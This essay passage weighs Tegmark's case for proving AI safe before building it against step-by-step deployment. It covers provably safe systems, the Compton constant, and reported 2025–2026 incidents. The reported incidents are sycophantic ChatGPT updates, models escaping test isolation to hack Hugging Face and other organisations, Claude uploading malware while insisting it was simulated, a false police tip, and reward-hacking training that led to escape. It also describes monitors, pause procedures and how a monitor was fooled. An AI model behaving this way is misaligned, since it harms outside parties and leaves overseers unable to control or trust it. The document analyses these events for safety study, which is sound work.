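In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark explains the four parts of proactive safety engineering through examples of things that went wrong. His main example for verification, which means checking that a system meets its requirements, is the Ariane 5 rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that the rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Guidance software had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed and the guidance unit shut down. The rocket's two guidance units were identical and failed a moment apart for the same reason, so they lacked the independence that Sandia's safety calculation for nuclear weapons depended on.

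According to BTW Media, engineers had reused the function from Ariane 4, although Ariane 5 did not need it after lift-off. The specification for the guidance system also left out the new rocket's trajectory, so the software could meet the specification and still fail in flight.

Validation means checking that the requirements themselves are right. Tegmark illustrates it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automatic trading programs disrupted US stock markets for about half an hour and some share prices fell to a cent. He says verification would not have helped, because the programs were not malfunctioning. They relied on assumptions that had stopped being true, such as that a share with a reported price of one cent was really worth one cent.

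Control means that a human operator can monitor a system and change what it does. During the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a warning light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close an important valve. Operators believed it showed whether the valve was closed, but the valve had stuck open. Security means protection against deliberate attacks. One of Tegmark's examples is the "Bashdoor" bug, which was present in Unix computers from 1989 until 2014.

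All of these lessons came from failures, which suggests that engineers learn what to check by getting something wrong. That fits the graded claim in the book but is harder to reconcile with the absolute one.

### Provably safe systems

In the same chapter, Tegmark says that he rolls his eyes when he reads that some new system is unhackable. He adds that AI systems will nevertheless need to be unhackable before people put them in charge of weapons or critical infrastructure. Six years later he proposed a way to get there. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want people to run powerful AI only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets their safety requirements. The process would go roughly like this:

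1. People write a precise specification of what the system must and must not do, with help from AI.
2. A neural network learns to do the task.
3. Another AI system studies the trained network and rewrites what it has learned as ordinary computer code.
4. AI also produces a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. A simple program checks the proof, and secure hardware refuses to run any code that fails the check.

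People would not have to trust the AI system that wrote the code and the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. AI may write everything except the checker. They also expect AI to find long proofs by dividing them into parts. A blind search for a 40-step proof with two options at each step covers about a trillion combinations, but two separate 20-step searches cover about two million in total.

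Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find that way. A system may still be safe if nobody has found a proof yet, but they argue that people would then be relying on evidence, which a hostile AI system could manipulate.

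Tegmark and Omohundro admit that parts of the plan do not exist. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials, and don't try to specify one like "don't drive humanity extinct". They also worry that only an AGI may be able to turn its own knowledge into code, in which case the method would not be available until the danger already existed.

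Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it could not show that the landing would succeed or even that a transistor would not fail. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

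Living things are even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that won't work without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists also lack the detailed measurements needed to start such a simulation. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would need to inspect the machine to know that the proof applied to it.

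A commenter on the essay replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one actually made. The commenter argued that a synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain known pathogens, which would not require simulating a body. The reply is fair, and this version of the idea is probably more promising, but it protects people only from dangers they have thought to list. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

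There has been progress since 2023, mostly on the mathematical side. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a demonstration with the physicist Ziming Liu. They trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool extracted the method as Python code. They then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark acknowledged that this was a toy example, but he predicted that AI would revolutionise the writing of such proofs. Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with the proofs, but he thinks the harder problems are writing the specification and modelling the world, which a better theorem prover does not solve.

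### The Compton constant

In the same talk, Tegmark said that AGI should be illegal unless its makers could at least quantify its safety. He and his students later defined one such measure, the Compton constant, as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control (Engels et al.). It is named after the physicist whom Oppenheimer consulted about the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had done a calculation like Compton's for highly advanced AI and found a 90% probability that such AI would pose an existential threat. He wanted the companies building superintelligence to do their own calculations. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules.

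Such a figure would supply the *p* that the break-even calculation needs, but current estimates are too far apart to do that. Engels and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts the probability at 10–20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it negligible. With the numbers used above, Amodei's range is just about acceptable and Tegmark's 90% is far too high. But if the loss from losing control were a hundred times the value of AI, the limit would fall to 1% and Amodei's range would also be too high.

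Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and critic of the technology industry, contrasted the two cases in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on his website Idle Words. He said that the bomb physicists could trust their predictions because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. When they were unsure how easily nitrogen fuses, they knew what to measure. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a system escapes control. Engels and colleagues studied simplified games in which one AI system tries to supervise another, and they leave a realistic estimate of the constant to future research. Tegmark's 90% is therefore much less secure than the physicists' result. Still, Cegłowski's point weakens that figure more than it weakens Tegmark's demand that companies justify their confidence, because a company that cannot calculate the risk cannot show that it is acceptably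 low.

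## The case for making AI safe step by step

Tegmark wants companies to show that the risk is acceptably low before they build superintelligence. His critics think this gets the order wrong, because people mostly learn how to make a technology safe by building it, testing it and correcting what fails. If the critics are right, banning early trials would leave people knowing less about safety.

### Trial without error

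The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He used the phrase "trial without error" for the rule that nobody may try anything new until they can show it will do no harm. He objected that this rule also blocks gains in safety, because the same thing often creates both danger and safety. A vaccine injures a few people and protects many more, so a regulator who refuses to accept any injuries also gives up the protection.

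Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, predicting particular dangers and preventing them, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. He thought anticipation worked well when people could predict a danger and knew how to stop it. When they couldn't, they were likely to put a lot of their resources into preventing the wrong danger and have less left for the one that came.

The mathematician John von Neumann had reached a similar view in 1955. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes him as expecting safety to come from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Von Neumann thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. But he also warned that technology had begun to affect the earth as a whole, which left less room for mistakes.

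Resilience requires survivors who can recover, so Wildavsky's argument doesn't apply to an unrecoverable failure. It is still a useful warning to anyone preparing for one, because people who predict a catastrophe may be mistaken and may give up real benefits while they wait.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against Tegmark at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. In 2024 he compared urgent calls to control superintelligent AI to urgent calls in 1925 to make long-haul jets safe. He argued that nobody could have made such jets safe before the turbojet was invented, and that engineers later did so through decades of careful refinement.

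The comparison with jets is a good reason to doubt that people can solve every safety problem before they know the design. But a plane crash leaves wreckage and plenty of people alive to study it, so trial and error works for jets, as it does for cars. Manufacturers also have to satisfy regulators before a new airliner carries passengers. LeCun also assumed that dangerous AI was a long way off. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had preliminary evidence that its next model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its risk framework.

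The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied Wildavsky's preference for resilience to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when models improve quickly. That would give people time to notice problems and adapt. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers, since this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen defences where the harm would occur, for example by improving filters for fraudulent emails. They also favour policies that help whether or not the worst fears are justified.

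This argument is persuasive about harms that depend on many people using AI. Slow adoption offers less protection against a model that does damage while its developers are still testing it, as happened in 2026.

### A series of systems

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, applies the step-by-step argument to AGI itself. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to practise was to treat weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need, so in 2019 the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects the first AGI to be one step in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and adds that gradual releases give society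 time to adapt.

The argument needs more than steady progress in ability, because the harm a system can do may still jump. A burglar who gets slightly better at picking locks every week can't enter a house until the week he can open its lock. OpenAI partly allows for this. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, and it may restrict a risky system to trusted users. In an older statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it promised to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

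Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. In his view, GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in stages and shared lessons along the way. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), he also worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the new account favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company can learn from each release and still be cautious, but if it waits for that much evidence, it will find some dangers too late.

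Paul Christiano has a better argument, because it accepts much of Tegmark's. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he separated two claims that people often run together:

1. People have to get safety right on the first critical try.
2. They can't learn how to do so from experiments and failures before it.

Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but not that researchers can't learn from failures before then. He thinks they can create small versions of the failures they fear, test remedies and improve them, as in any other field. He worries that a company can move on without solving the problem, and that it has no clear way to know which small failures resemble the dangerous one. So he thinks the critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

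An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is close to what he had in mind. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. It had behaved much less badly before the training. The researchers learned, without anyone being hurt, that one kind of training flaw can lead to dangerous behaviour. They could do this because the model was still weak enough to study safely.

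### Approval before release

Late in 2025, Tegmark debated the superintelligence statement on the podcast *Doom Debates* with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark proposed regulating AI like medicines. Before releasing a system, a company would have to convince independent experts, with numbers, that the system's benefits outweighed its harms. A system that designs DNA would have to meet many more requirements than a translation program. He pointed out that the builder of a nuclear reactor must already show that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

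Ball preferred the traditional American order, in which people build a technology, use it, deal with the harms in court and eventually write standards based on experience. Without that experience, he thought, regulators tend to write standards that are "unrealistic and burdensome". He also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them under constraints. In his view, a ban that allowed only one approved group to do this would give that group a dangerous monopoly.

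Ball also objected that regulation fixes old assumptions in place. The FDA, the US drug regulator, judges treatments by their average effect on large groups, although cancer differs so much between patients that many may need personalized treatments. With a technology as general as AI, he expected threatened industries to use the approval process to block useful changes.

Tegmark was happy to rely on learning from mistakes for most AI tools. He objected only when the risk passed a certain level, as he thought it did with hydrogen bombs and superintelligence. Ball agreed that lawsuits don't work for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for a pandemic and nobody could sue after extinction. Ball had opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, but he backed a narrower one a year later because new reasoning models had convinced him that the biological and hacking risks were real.

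Much of their disagreement is therefore about probability. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Under the break-even rule, a risk is worth taking if its probability times the loss is less than the technology's total benefit. At 0.01%, the risk is worth taking if the loss is less than 10,000 times the benefit, but at Tegmark's 90%, the loss must be less than about 1.1 times the benefit.

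Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. This history supports requiring approval before release better than his version does. But Congress gave the FDA that power in 1938 only because a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 Americans the year before. A clinical trial is also trial and error, on a few volunteers instead of the whole population.

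Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, takes a position between the two. He thinks people have made technology safer mostly by reacting to accidents, and that they need to anticipate more as technology becomes more powerful. His model is the 1975 Asilomar conference. Genetic engineers paused some of their experiments for about eight months while they worked out safety procedures. Crawford wants any ban on research to be narrow or temporary, and he doubts that people can foresee every danger, since nobody guessed at first that X-rays were harmful. His view is very close to the graded claim in *Life 3.0*. It offers less guidance on superintelligence, where a pause might have to last until scientists solved a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

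### What the accidents of 2025 and 2026 showed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. For this update, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Wentworth had warned about this flaw, in which training rewards whatever people like.

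OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It said it would add tests for flattery, take testers' impressions more seriously and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. This is a good case for iterative deployment, because the public quickly found a problem the laboratory had missed.

The accidents of 2026 were harder to see. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that they got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real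 organisations' systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions similar cases at Meta.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic added a fourth case and examined the first three in detail. In all four tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept claiming to be in a simulation despite considerable evidence against this. Another model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when researchers reran that test from various points, it usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

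Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported a different kind of accident, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

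| Accident | When it happened | What happened next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters users | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to withdraw the update on 28 April | 3 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic discovers it in August | About 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic tells the police on 7 October | 81 days |

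People noticed the problem fastest in the product that millions were using, which supports OpenAI's case for release. But the accidents closest to the one Tegmark fears happened in tests that nobody was watching closely. Anthropic missed the January case in its first search, of about 141,000 records, and found it while collecting records for an outside evaluator. It later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

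Approval before release would not have prevented these accidents, because the models caused them during testing. In his debate with Ball, Tegmark made a more suitable comparison, to laboratories that need permission before they experiment on dangerous viruses. OpenAI later moved in that direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning.

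### Whether the fixes will hold

The companies did learn from these failures, in some ways quickly. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, whereas the first US state law requiring people to wear seat belts came 25 years after Volvo's belt. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It now has monitors that can block a model's attempt to escape, and it requires outside testers to check that their systems are isolated.

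OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September it disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It then paused training of its most advanced models again and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's safety standard, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). That decision supports Ball's prediction that companies would hold back a model if they thought it was dangerous enough.

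Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, a monitor alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An hour is short compared with seven months, but it may be a long time for a system that works much faster than people.

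In a simulation based on one of the accidents, Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If a model faced ten such situations, each independent of the others, the expected number of harmful actions would fall from eight to three. That is a large improvement if people can recover from each one. But a newer model would still have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of taking at least one harmful action, so the improvement would hardly matter if a single one were unrecoverable.

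Real models would rarely meet a situation like this, and they would normally have other safeguards around them. OpenAI relies on several layers of defence, so that all of them must fail before anyone is harmed. Like Sandia's paired safety systems, the layers help most if they fail independently. In Anthropic's tests, however, one of the new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 accident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor and the model would have failed together, much as the twin guidance units on Ariane 5 did. Other monitors would have caught the accident.

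Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning either. In July it had blamed the accidents mainly on operational mistakes, but by September it thought the models' behaviour was a large part of the problem. Its checks before release had not revealed how serious that behaviour was, although it had been looking for problems. Anthropic says that in February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to cheat. By April it had been adding training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them.

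None of this proves that the fixes will fail on stronger models, but the companies can't yet show that they will work. OpenAI admits that new complexity at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Finding the right limit by trial and error would be risky, since a system that had passed the limit might be able to stop people from enforcing it.
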